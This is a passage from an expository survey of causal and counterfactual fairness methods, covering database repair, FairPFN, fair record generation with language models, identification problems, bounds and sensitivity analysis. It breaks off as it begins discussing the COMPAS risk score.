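The smallest repair need not be the fairest. Suppose education is admissible and group is not. An exact repair of the 1,000 loans then takes at least 42 changes. Among people with low education, it could delete 30 members of group A who repaid, which raises group A's default rate at that education level from 40% to 50%. Among people with high education, it could delete 11 members of group B who defaulted and add one who repaid, which lowers group B's rate at that level from 20% to 10%.

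Both groups now default at the same rate at each level of education, either 50% or 10%. At each level, the smaller group has moved to the larger group's rate, so education now makes a difference of 40 points. If the bank applied these rates to its original borrowers, group B's average estimate would be 19.4 points higher than group A's. Deleting the group variable leaves a gap of 17 points. A different repair, which keeps the number of defaults at each level of education, gives exactly the race-blind estimates. Both repairs satisfy the independence condition, so who benefits depends on how the analyst counts changes.

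### A world that ought to exist

In *What Is Fairness?* (2022), Bothmann and colleagues propose a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no causal effects, either on the outcome or on anything else that influences it. Fairness then means treating people according to what they would be like there. Nobody can observe this world, so an analyst has to approximate it by removing the estimated effects of protected attributes from real data.

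On this view, accuracy and fairness do not conflict in principle, because a model has to be accurate about the desired world to treat people as they deserve. But as with the wine ratings, no one has data known to be fair on which to test the model.

| Approach | Fairness assumption | What it keeps | New applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest fair world | Chosen path effects are zero on average | As much of the observed distribution as possible | Average over variables whose distribution changed |
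| Rank preservation | Group matters only through resolving variables | Ranks within each group, and resolving variables | Translate into the baseline group |
| Database repair | Outcome is independent of inadmissible variables given admissible ones | Most of the records | Use admissible variables as they are |
| Normatively desired world | Protected attributes have no effects | Whatever those attributes did not cause | Translate into the desired world |

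### Doing without a causal graph

Most of these methods need a causal graph, which a bank may not have. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that does not need one. They generated about 1.5 million random causal models, each with a binary protected attribute. They used each model to produce a biased data set, then removed every arrow leaving the protected attribute to produce a fair set of outcomes. They trained the network to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. When a user supplies a new data set and specifies which column is protected, the network makes fair predictions without further training.

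In 40% of 600 synthetic data sets with known causes, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, although some competitors had access to the true causal model. On the law school and Adult data, the protected attribute's average effect on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. Changing the attribute shifted individual predictions by at most 0.05 on the law school data and 0.2 on the Adult data.

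FairPFN does not need a graph from its user, but it still depends on the causal assumptions in the random models that Robertson and colleagues chose for training. If several causal explanations fit a data set, the network's answer reflects how often each kind appeared in training. The training models never included influences on the protected attribute, and when a data set has them, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier and removes none of the attribute's effect. The results on real data also rely on graphs that the researchers assumed in order to measure the effects.

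FairPFN handles only one binary protected attribute at a time. When Robertson and colleagues protected race in the law school data, the predictions became more strongly correlated with sex. FairPFN also blocks every causal path from the protected attribute, so a bank that considers education legitimate could not use the current version.

### Fair records for language models

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies rank preservation to text. In its example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst gives a language model a person's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. Without correction, the model may reproduce stereotypes.

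The CFG system first identifies the variables in the request. It fits a statistical model to survey data on the relevant population and gets a causal diagram, either from a collection or from a language model. The user chooses which effects to remove, and CFG adapts the data with Plečko and Meinshausen's software. Finally, it draws a record from the adapted data and tells the language model to write a story with those values.

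The user can make exceptions for business necessity by listing variables that justify a difference. CFG then leaves open every path that passes through at least one of them. If education is on the list for salary, CFG leaves the path sex → education → employment → salary open but closes sex → employment → salary. If a listed variable has a cause that sex also affects, listing that cause too makes the permitted effects identifiable. Otherwise CFG relies on the assumption about ranks.

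Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with four language models on three American surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all effects, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects through education in the synthetic population, part of the salary gap remained, as intended.

CFG chooses the values before the four language models write the stories, which makes the models' close agreement less impressive. When a reader model extracted the values from the two smallest models' stories, about 99% matched those CFG had supplied. The test shows that language models can follow such instructions, but the fairness of the stories depends on the survey, the diagram and the user's exceptions.

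New cases are again a problem when a user supplies a real person's education and asks only for a salary. That education may already reflect the effect of sex, so adding a salary from the fair world mixes the two worlds. Okanović and colleagues suggest overwriting the education as well. This is harmless for a fictional character, but a real applicant might object if a bank replaced their qualifications.

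### Could everyone prefer a less fair policy?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, question whether decisions should satisfy causal fairness constraints at all. They consider a college that can admit a limited share of applicants. Each stakeholder values an applicant x at

u(x) = P(x would graduate if admitted) + λ · 1[x belongs to the under-represented group]

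where the last factor is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Stakeholders may disagree about λ, the value of diversity, as long as it is not negative. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy within the college's limit is better for every stakeholder.

They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or its path-specific version is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true of any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, which requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. It also requires the values u(x) to vary continuously, without large clusters of ties.

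Policies that are not dominated admit everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. A fairness constraint adds equations that the cut-offs must satisfy. Together with the limit on places, these equations usually outnumber the cut-offs, so they can all hold only by coincidence.

In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college sees only race and a test score, and race affects the score through educational opportunity. Closing that path leaves only one kind of policy, a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. To see why, let d(x) be the probability of admission and x* the applicant with the highest one. Fairness requires

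d(x*) = Σ d(x) · P(x* would have been x in the other group)

No term d(x) exceeds d(x*), so the average can equal d(x*) only if every possible x has the same chance as x*. If an applicant could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the chance d(x*). Applying the equation to the remaining applicants gives them the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by score.

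The lottery result depends on how uncertain the counterfactuals are. According to Nilforoshan and colleagues, it fails if changing race would shift every score by the same amount. In the earlier example where belonging to group A adds ten points, the college could admit members of group A with at least 75 points and members of group B with at least 65. Fair Add, the law-school predictor that subtracts the effects of race and sex, assumes such a constant shift. Rank preservation also gives each score a single counterpart, so the result fails there too. The dominance theorem for path-specific fairness does not cover these one-to-one models either. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such models to be the exception, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ between people.

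Another reply is that the result applies to stakeholders who care only about who graduates and which groups they come from. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for unequal schooling to affect admission may accept fewer graduates to prevent it. The result is more troubling for people who support these constraints because they expect them to help a disadvantaged group. In the simulation, the college could have admitted more members of that group and produced more graduates by ignoring the constraint.

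## Can counterfactual fairness be determined from data?

Counterfactual fairness depends on what an applicant's education, address or income would have been if the same applicant had belonged to another group. A bank's records contain only applicants' actual details, so the bank has to infer the missing facts from those records and from assumptions about how the records came about.

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the recorded data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. If two causal models satisfy the assumptions and fit the data equally well but give different values, the quantity is not identified, and collecting more data of the same kind will not determine which value is correct.

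Nabi and Shpitser illustrate this with invented hiring data in which the sensitive characteristic is a criminal conviction. Half of the applicants are men, and 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. Employers hire 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one. For women the figures are 1% and 5%. Overall, employers hire 5.95% of people with convictions and 5.15% of people without. These rates are similar because almost everyone with a conviction is a man, and employers prefer men. If convictions were assigned at random, the hiring rates would be 3.5% with a conviction (the average of 6% and 1%) and 12.5% without. This effect is identified if gender is the only common cause of convictions and hiring, and if the records include it. If the records omit gender, the same hiring figures are consistent with many different effects.

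Three obstacles can prevent identification:

- **Unknown graph:** several graphs may fit the data and disagree about what group membership affects.
- **Latent confounders:** something unrecorded may affect two of the recorded variables, as gender does in the hiring example if nobody records it.
- **Missing pairs:** each person belongs to one group, so nobody can observe the same person's outcomes in both.

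The missing pairs remain a problem even if the bank knows the graph and there are no confounders.

### One person in two groups

Suppose a university admits everyone who passes a test, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B pass. Group membership affects the test result, and nothing else affects both membership and the result. We want to know how many applicants would have received a different decision if they had belonged to the other group.

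Let q be the share of people who would pass whether they were in group A or group B. Then 60% − q would pass only in group A, and 40% − q only in group B. The decision depends on group for everyone in these two categories, who make up 100% − 2q of the population. Since q can be anything from 0% to 40%, this share can be anything from 20% to 100%.

The answer depends on how background factors enter the equation for passing. Let u be a background factor spread evenly between 0 and 1.

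| Equation for passing | Pass in A | Pass in B | Different decision in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| u below 0.6 in A, u below 0.4 in B | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| A separate, unrelated factor in each group | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| u below 0.6 in A, u above 0.6 in B | 60% | 40% | 100% |

In the top row, the same qualities help people in both groups, but members of group B need more of them. In the bottom row, whatever helps a person in one group hurts them in the other. The university's records fit all three rows. Even if people could be assigned to groups at random, an experiment would not distinguish the rows, because it would give the same pass rates of 60% and 40%. But someone from group A who passed would have had a two-in-three chance of passing in group B according to the top row, and no chance according to the bottom row.

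The unequal rates show that the policy is not counterfactually fair, because at least 20% of applicants would have received a different decision had they belonged to the other group. Equal rates are less informative. If half of each group passes, the share of applicants whose decision would change can be anything from 0% to 100%, so a policy can satisfy demographic parity even when every decision depends on group. If 60% of each group passes, the maximum is 80%, because at least 20% of applicants must pass whichever group they belong to.

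*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives a model of university admissions in which each decision depends on the toss of a fair coin. In every department, the result that admits a man rejects a woman, and vice versa. Men and women each have a 50% chance of admission in every department, so sex and admission are independent among applicants to the same department. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different and their department the same.

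A further assumption, that belonging to group A never turns a pass into a fail, can rule out such cases. Nobody then passes only in group B, so the share of changed decisions is exactly 20% when the pass rates are 60% and 40%, and zero when they are equal. The assumption is plausible where discrimination runs in only one direction, but the records cannot confirm it.

### Two graphs with the same data

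Kilbertus and colleagues prove a related result about unresolved discrimination, which is influence of the sensitive variable that reaches a prediction without passing through a resolving variable. They show that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. A criterion is observational if, like demographic parity, it depends only on the joint distribution of the sensitive variable, the features, the outcome and the prediction.

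The proof uses two graphs over the same variables, where x₁ is resolving and x₂ is not:

- In one graph, s affects x₁, and x₁ affects the outcome Y. The variable x₂ is x₁ − s. The best predictor of Y uses only x₁.
- In the other graph, s affects Y directly, and Y affects x₂. The variable x₁ is x₂ + s. The best predictor uses s and x₂.

Here s and Y each take the value 1 or −1. Kilbertus and colleagues choose the equations so that both graphs give exactly the same data. For people with s = 1, for example, x₁ comes from a bell curve centred on 2 with probability 88% and from one centred on 0 with probability 12%. In both graphs, the probability that Y is 1 given the other variables is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁)), and the best predictor's score equals x₁.

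If the first graph is true, s influences the score only through the resolving variable, so there is no unresolved discrimination. If the second is true, s influences the score directly and through Y and x₂, so the same score shows unresolved discrimination. A criterion that depends only on the distribution must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The example works only with finely tuned numbers. The second graph has an arrow from s to Y, yet the two are independent given x₁, which violates faithfulness. With slightly different numbers, the arrow would be detectable from the data. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this but reply that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors, because a designer may deliberately cancel one influence with another.

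The verdict on the second graph also depends on which inputs the predictor uses. Since x₂ + s equals x₁, a predictor that took x₁ as its input would give each person the same score as one that used x₂ and s, but it would show no unresolved discrimination. The theorem therefore shows that observational criteria cannot settle every case, but not how often they fail. The missing pairs are a more general problem, because the 20% to 100% range in the admissions example involved no fine tuning.

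### Identifying a direct effect

Average effects are easier to identify than individual effects. In all three rows of the table above, belonging to group A raises the average pass rate by 20 points. The average direct effect of group can also be identified, but doing so requires more assumptions.

The natural direct effect involves an outcome that nobody ever has, because it combines membership of one group with the mediator value from the other. Nabi and Shpitser set out what an analyst has to assume, where c stands for recorded background characteristics such as age:

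- Consistency: a person's actual outcome is the one the model gives for their actual group.
- Conditional ignorability: among people with the same c, nothing unrecorded is a common cause of any two of group, mediator and outcome.
- Sequential ignorability: among people with the same c, the mediator value a person would have in one group gives no information about the outcome they would have in the other group at any fixed mediator value.

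Sequential ignorability concerns the same person in two groups, so no experiment can test it directly. If all these assumptions hold, the direct effect is given by the mediation formula:

Σ (E[Y | s = 1, m, c] − E[Y | s = 0, m, c]) · p(m | s = 0, c) · p(c)

where the sum runs over the values of m and c. The formula compares the two groups at each value of the mediator and weights each comparison by how common that value is in the group with s = 0.

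In the loan example, education is the mediator and there are no background characteristics. Group A's default rate is 10 points lower at each level of education, so the direct effect of belonging to group A is −10 points. The total effect is −24.5 points, which leaves −14.5 points for the path through education. The formal-equality estimate also leaves a 14.5-point gap between the groups, so if the assumptions hold, it removes exactly the direct effect. Johnson and colleagues derived this estimate without making causal claims.

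Since this effect is an average, it can be zero even if one department favours men and another favours women, as Bhadane and colleagues note.

### Berkeley with a hidden common cause

The mediation formula fails if something unrecorded affects both the mediator and the outcome. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the original analysis of Berkeley admissions in an exchange published in 1977. An applicant's state of residence, for example, might influence both which department they chose and whether they got in. Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another possible common cause.

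Suppose that half of the applicants of each sex have strong technical skills, which the records do not show. All the men apply to engineering, but women apply only if their skills are strong. The department admits 60% of the men with strong skills, 20% of the other men, and 40% of the women. It therefore admits 40% of applicants of each sex, even though the rate for women is 20 points lower than the rate for equally skilled men. A department that admitted 40% of these applicants regardless of sex or skill would have the same records.

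Department choice is a collider here, so sex and skill are related among people who apply to the same department.

Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the Berkeley data while allowing for a common cause of this kind. The direct effect of sex is then not identified, but the data would still show that one exists if they violated the instrumental inequality, which the loan records satisfied earlier. Here sex takes the place of group, and department that of education. Using the six largest departments, they drew a million samples from the probable values of the true proportions, and none violated the inequality.

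Bhadane and colleagues also prove that whenever data of this form satisfy the inequality, some model without a direct effect fits them exactly. Models with a direct effect can fit the same data, so they conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions is "undecidable" from these data. The conclusion is the same for three definitions of fairness: that the graph has no arrow from sex to admission, that changing applicants' sex would not alter any department's admission rate, and that it would not alter any individual's decision. These definitions differ in strength but place the same restrictions on the data.

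This conclusion is more cautious than the usual one, that department choice explains the gap, but it does not make discrimination any more likely. Settling the matter requires information about applicants' qualifications, or a reason to believe that nothing unrecorded affected both decisions.

Nabi and Shpitser advise measuring the hidden cause in such cases, if possible. Otherwise, an analyst can constrain a larger effect that is identified and includes the unwanted path, although this limits discrimination only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign. A third option is to calculate bounds. Nabi and Shpitser reject Zhang, Wu and Wu's approach of removing arrows from the graph until the effect is identified, because a fair result in an altered graph implies nothing about the real world.

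### When one variable needs two values

Some path-specific effects are not identified even when there are no hidden variables. Suppose education affects default both directly and through address, and the bank wants to measure only the effect along group → education → default. To calculate the effect of belonging to group A instead of group B along this path, the bank has to use the education each person would have had in group A for education's direct effect on default, but the education the same person would have had in group B to work out their address.

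Education is then called a recanting witness, because it takes the value it would have in group A along one path and the value it would have in group B along the other. The effect depends on how the education people would have in group A relates to the education the same people would have in group B, which again nobody can observe.

For example, suppose that 70% of people would have high education if they were in group A, and 30% would if they were in group B. Everyone with high education lives in North, and nobody else does. The risk of default is 30 percentage points lower for people who have both high education and a North address, but neither helps on its own. If everyone were in group B, 30% would have both, which would lower the average risk by nine points. If we then gave everyone the education they would have had in group A but kept their group B addresses, only people who would have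 high education in both groups would benefit. They could be 0% to 30% of the population, so the average risk would fall by between zero and nine points. Compared with the original nine-point reduction, the effect along the path is therefore between no change and a nine-point increase in risk.

This problem does not arise if the contributions of education and address add up, because the average then depends only on how common each is. The earlier linear example could therefore assign two points to the path from group through education and address to default. A bank can check its records for interactions between the two variables, but if it finds any, it cannot separate these paths without a further assumption.

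### Predicting from what group does not affect

A bank can avoid needing the missing pairs by predicting only from variables that s does not affect. An applicant's age, for example, would be the same in either group, so the bank does not have to guess what it would have been in the other group. The bank only has to know which variables are non-descendants of s, meaning those that cannot be reached from s by following the arrows. It does not need any equations.

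The drawback is that few useful variables qualify. *Counterfactual Fairness* acknowledges that in many problems nearly every recorded variable is a descendant of race or sex. In the law school data, this rules out all the test scores and grades.

The bank may also be unsure which variables descend from the sensitive variable s. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) consider the case where several causal graphs fit the data. They call a variable a definite descendant if it descends from s in every graph, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none, and a possible descendant if it does so in only some. Their stricter method, Fair, uses only definite non-descendants. Fair Relax adds possible descendants, which makes predictions more accurate but may violate counterfactual fairness.

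Suppose the records contain sex, education and occupation, and the only independence in the data is between sex and occupation among equally educated people. Three graphs fit:

- sex → education → occupation
- sex ← education ← occupation
- sex ← education → occupation

Education and occupation are descendants of sex in the first graph but not in the others, so both are possible descendants. If we add that neither education nor occupation can affect a person's sex, only the first graph is left, and both become definite descendants.

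Zuo and colleagues prove in general that if no recorded variable affects s, every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of s, even if the direction of some arrows remains unknown. The bank can then choose its variables as well as if it knew the whole graph.

The assumption is safer for sex than for religion, which may depend on where a person was born. Zuo and colleagues also assume that there are no latent confounders and no selection bias, which is hard to accept in lending. A bank usually has repayment data only for people it lent to. If its past decisions depended on both group and income, the two can be correlated among borrowers even if group does not affect income, and the procedure may wrongly infer an arrow between them.

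### Assuming additive noise

If there are too few non-descendants, the bank can assume an equation and use it to work out the missing pairs. The usual assumption is additive noise, where each variable is a function of its causes plus an error term, as in the earlier equation score = 60 + 10s + u. Each person would have the same u in either group, so every score in one group has exactly one counterpart in the other.

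Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows how much depends on the shared error term. Suppose that test scores follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 60 in group B and 70 in group A, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. We can learn all of these numbers from the data, but not ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would get in the two groups. The table shows how an applicant from group B who scored 75 would probably have done in group A.

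| Correlation ρ | Expected score in A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 70 | 10 |

Additive noise is the case where ρ is 1. This applicant is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. A prediction based on that distance would be the same in group A only if the applicant were certain to score 85 there. No experiment could show which row is correct, because nobody can take the test as a member of both groups.

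Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, says the paper used simple error terms for illustration and did not present them as universally valid. The paper describes such models as conjectures to revise when new data contradict them. But data cannot contradict the bank's choice of ρ, so the bank has to defend it by argument.

A weaker assumption is sometimes enough to determine how two applicants should be ranked, though not how far apart they should be. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic had objected that a counterfactually fair law school might treat an exceptional applicant with a serious disability as average. In reply, Silva assumes only that the disability never raises anyone's score. Suppose that two applicants have the same score and one of them has the disability. That applicant would have scored at least as high without it, and the other would have scored no higher with it. If the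 prediction increases with both the actual and the counterfactual score, the applicant with the disability ranks at least as high as the other.

### Is it just demographic parity?

Some researchers think the counterfactual framework adds little. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) offer two theorems to support this view in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*.

If background factors are independent of group, every counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness requires each person's prediction to have the same distribution whichever group they belong to. So group B as a whole would receive the same mix of predictions if its members belonged to group A. Because background factors are equally common in the two groups, the actual members of group A also receive this mix. Rosenblatt and Witter point out that this gives a simple test, since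 a predictor that violates parity cannot be counterfactually fair under this assumption. The university with pass rates of 60% and 40% fails this test.

The other theorem, in the opposite direction, is that any predictor that satisfies parity can be modified to become counterfactually fair. In the proof, the original predictor's output is named the latent variable u, and the new predictor outputs u. By parity, u is independent of group. Changing a person's group while keeping u fixed does not change the new prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

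Silva objects that calling a number a latent variable does not make it a cause that would stay the same if the person's group changed. Suppose half of each group passes a test, but every applicant would have had the opposite result in the other group. Because the decisions satisfy parity, each applicant's decision would be treated as a background factor unaffected by group, and the process would count as fair under the proof.

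Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they are given only a predictor and can build a causal model of their choice, whereas Nilforoshan and colleagues fix the causal model first and find that parity is not enough. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that for any predictor that satisfies parity, some causal model makes it fair, but Silva shows that another model can fit the data equally well and make it unfair. If a bank wants to know what would have happened to its actual applicants, Silva is right that parity does not establish counterfactual fairness.

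Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity. If birthplace affects religion, a prediction based on birthplace is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, because changing someone's religion would not change where they were born. But the average prediction may still differ between religions. Path-specific versions, which let a bank use education even if group membership affects it, do not imply parity either.

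Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments in which two simple methods did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. The simple methods adjust predictions so that every group has the same distribution of predictions and people keep their order within their group. However, one of the three existing algorithms used every variable except the protected ones. As Silva objects, this is the race-blind approach that *Counterfactual Fairness* argues against. The corresponding method in that paper uses only non-descendants of the protected variables. The simple methods are counterfactually fair only if people would have had the same rank in the other group, which is the assumption Plečko and Meinshausen make when they adapt data.

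### When a group criterion is enough

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group fairness criterion in certain situations, and that the right criterion depends on how the bias entered the data.

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects how the outcome is recorded | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
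| Group and outcome affect who is in the data | Ill people and richer people have more laboratory tests | Equalised odds: predictions are independent of group among people with the same outcome |
| Group and predictors affect who is in the data | People choose a bank partly because of their finances and their group | Calibration: outcomes are independent of group among people with the same prediction |

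They tested this on the Adult income data, adding an invented protected characteristic and each kind of bias in turn. Their counterfactually fair predictor uses the same formula as the discrimination-free insurance price. In each case, the groups differed by less than half a percentage point on the matching criterion. On the other criteria they differed by 8 to 82 percentage points, so choosing the wrong criterion could make a fair predictor look very unfair.

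The equivalences require the association between group and outcome to be "purely spurious". This means that group does not affect the real outcome, and that once a person's group is known, only the part of the record unaffected by group helps to predict the outcome. Lending often violates this condition. If worse schools leave members of group B with lower incomes, and lower incomes cause defaults, then group affects default and none of the three equivalences applies.

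Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which rules out cases where opposite effects on different people cancel exactly. This assumption is reasonable for a predictor that nobody has adjusted to satisfy parity. But they suggest using existing tools for group fairness to make a predictor counterfactually fair. A model trained to satisfy parity may do so by making one influence of group cancel another, which is how Kilbertus and colleagues expect faithfulness to fail. If the bank has trained its model to produce equal rates, those rates are therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness. Unequal rates remain good evidence against it wherever parity is the matching criterion, because the inference from counterfactual fairness to parity does not depend on faithfulness.

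## What can be said when latent confounders prevent an exact answer?

Even when data and assumptions do not determine a quantity exactly, they usually rule out some values. Computing the range that remains is called partial identification. One example is the last section's range of 20% to 100% for the share of university applicants whose result depends on their group.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, state the general procedure as a pair of optimisation problems. An analyst finds the smallest and largest amounts of unfairness among all causal models that satisfy the assumptions and reproduce the records. If a regulator tolerates an effect of up to 5 percentage points, the prediction model passes when the whole range between these two values is within that limit and fails when the whole range is outside it. If the range crosses the limit, the analyst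 can't determine whether the model passes.

### Best and worst cases

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in a paper also titled *Counterfactual Fairness*, assume that the analyst knows the graph and that there are no latent confounders, so the only obstacle left is that nobody belongs to both groups. They prove that a person's counterfactual prediction is then unidentified exactly when the known facts about that person include something, such as education, that group membership affects and that affects the prediction. They compute bounds by replacing the missing value with the most and least favourable ones.

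The full model from the loan example gives a poorly educated member of group B a 50% risk of default. If group affects education, the same person in group A would have had an estimate of 40% with low education or 10% with high education. The estimate would have fallen by 10 to 40 points, so the model is unfair to this person in either case. A well-educated member of group B has an estimate of 20%, which could have fallen by 10 points or risen by 20, so the bounds do not determine whether the estimate would have risen or fallen.

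Wu, Zhang and Wu tested their bounds on artificial data for which they could compute the true effects. With a limit of 5 points in either direction, the bounds correctly showed unfairness for three of four types of people. For the fourth, the true effect was −3.8 points, so the model was acceptable, but the bounds were too wide to show this, running from −8.2 to 14.7 points.

They also adjusted classifiers so that even the worst case stayed within the limit. With logistic regression, the adjusted classifier was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 56.6% for a model that used only non-descendants of the sensitive variable. A model that assumed additive noise exceeded the limit for two of the four types. For one of those types, a change of group would have reversed every decision.

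### Response types

These bounds are wider than necessary because they ignore how common each level of education is in the other group. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, found the tightest possible bounds with a method that Balke and Pearl had developed in 1994. A hidden factor can take any form, but it matters only through how it makes a person respond to the recorded variables. If those variables have few values, there are only finitely many ways to respond. In the university example, where 60% of group A and 40% of group B pass, there are four:

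| Response type | Result in group A | Result in group B | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | Pass | Pass | q |
| Passes only in A | Pass | Fail | 60% − q |
| Passes only in B | Fail | Pass | 40% − q |
| Never passes | Fail | Fail | q |

The shares must be non-negative, add up to 100% and reproduce the recorded pass rates. Under these constraints, the smallest possible combined share of the two middle types is 20% and the largest is 100%. Finding these bounds is a linear programme, which standard software can solve, because the constraints and the target are all sums of shares.

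In a larger graph, every variable has its own response types, and the unknowns are the shares of people with each combination. A yes-or-no variable has 4 types if it has one yes-or-no cause, 16 if it has two, and 256 if it has three. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by using types only for the variables that prevent identification.

In the loan example, 18.2% of group B and 66.7% of group A have high education. With no latent confounders, between 59% and 81% of the poorly educated members of group B would therefore have been well educated had they been in group A. Their average estimate would then have been between 15.6% and 22.2%, a much narrower range than 10% to 40%. For the well-educated members of group B, the new method gives the same range as the old one.

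The same calculation works for many definitions of unfairness. Wu and colleagues write them all as a single effect with two settings, the known facts about a person, o, and the paths that count, π:

P(Ŷ with s₁ along π and s₀ elsewhere | o) − P(Ŷ with s₀ | o)

If o is empty and π includes every path, the measure is the total effect. If o includes all of a person's recorded characteristics, it measures counterfactual fairness. If π is also restricted to paths through proxies, it measures indirect discrimination against an individual, which the paper says nobody had studied before.

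In artificial data without latent confounders, the new bounds placed one path-specific effect between 0.177 and 0.184, while an earlier method gave a range from −0.261 to 0.266. The true value was 0.179. The Adult income data was used for a second comparison, with people divided into eight types by age, education and marital status. With a limit of 10 points, the bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu determine whether the decisions are fair for four of the types, and the new bounds do so for five.

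Each of the four ranges was exactly 100 percentage points wide once Wu and colleagues added a latent variable that affected all the others. One ran from −45.5 to 54.5 points, when the true effect was 15.1. In the records, people of this type had a 45.5% chance of a favourable decision in their own group, but the data did not narrow their counterfactual chance in the other group, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

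### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis makes such ranges useful by limiting the strength of the latent confounder and then varying the limit. The analyst assumes a confounder of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats with stronger confounders until the conclusion changes. Experts then judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this approach to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

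Kilbertus and colleagues applied this to the law school data. Their predictor resembles Fair Add and assumes that the remainders of a student's undergraduate grades and test score are independent. A hidden cause such as diligence could make them correlated. For each possible correlation, the researchers fitted a second causal model, used it to generate every student's grades and score under a different race, and fed these into the original predictor. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction.

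Unfairness rose as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. At every correlation, unfairness was lower than the figures they give for a model with all the variables and for one that omits race. The comparison is not direct, though, because they scored those two models by their distance from the fair predictor's estimates, not by how much the estimates change with race.

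The test is also easier to pass than it seems. If all the equations are linear and a hidden cause increases the correlation between grades and test scores, the original model overstates the effect of grades on test scores but understates the direct effect of race by exactly enough to compensate. It therefore still subtracts the right total effect of race, and the predictor stays fair however strong the correlation is. If the hidden cause is unrelated to race, as this analysis assumes, only nonlinear relationships or interactions can make the predictor unfair.

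Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes that are related to the sensitive characteristic. They measure the strength of such a cause by a number Γ. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and a Γ of 2 means that, among people with the same recorded background, no hidden trait is more than twice as common in one group as in the other. For any Γ, their formulas give the tightest bounds on the average direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious effect is the part of the gap in outcomes between groups that comes from common causes of group and outcome.

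They then trained a neural network to keep even the worst values in these ranges close to zero. They compared it with an ordinary network and with one that is fair only if nothing is hidden, using artificial data in which a hidden variable affected both group and outcome:

| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
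| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The ordinary fairness constraint already removed most of the indirect effect. Training for the worst case mainly reduced the direct effect, although the results for the middle network varied a lot across the five runs. Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the network trained for the worst case predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the prison data, and the guarantee holds only if the chosen Γ is large enough.

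Fawkes and colleagues use the same approach for other flaws in the data, such as wrong outcome labels and people missing from the records. They trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups. If up to 5% of the labels are wrong and up to 5% of the population is missing, the gap between the groups could be as large as the measure allows, partly because all the errors could fall on a category that makes up less than 5% of the records. Across 14 data sets, demographic parity was the least fragile measure because it does not depend on the outcome labels.

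Bounds can be narrow because of a bad assumption, even when the data are not very informative. When Fawkes and colleagues removed one arrow from a graph of reoffending data, their estimate of the false negative rate narrowed from a range to an exact value. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see which added assumptions produce the result.

### The COMPAS risk score

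COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, used ProPublica's data to estimate how race, age and sex affect the score when there may be latent confounders.

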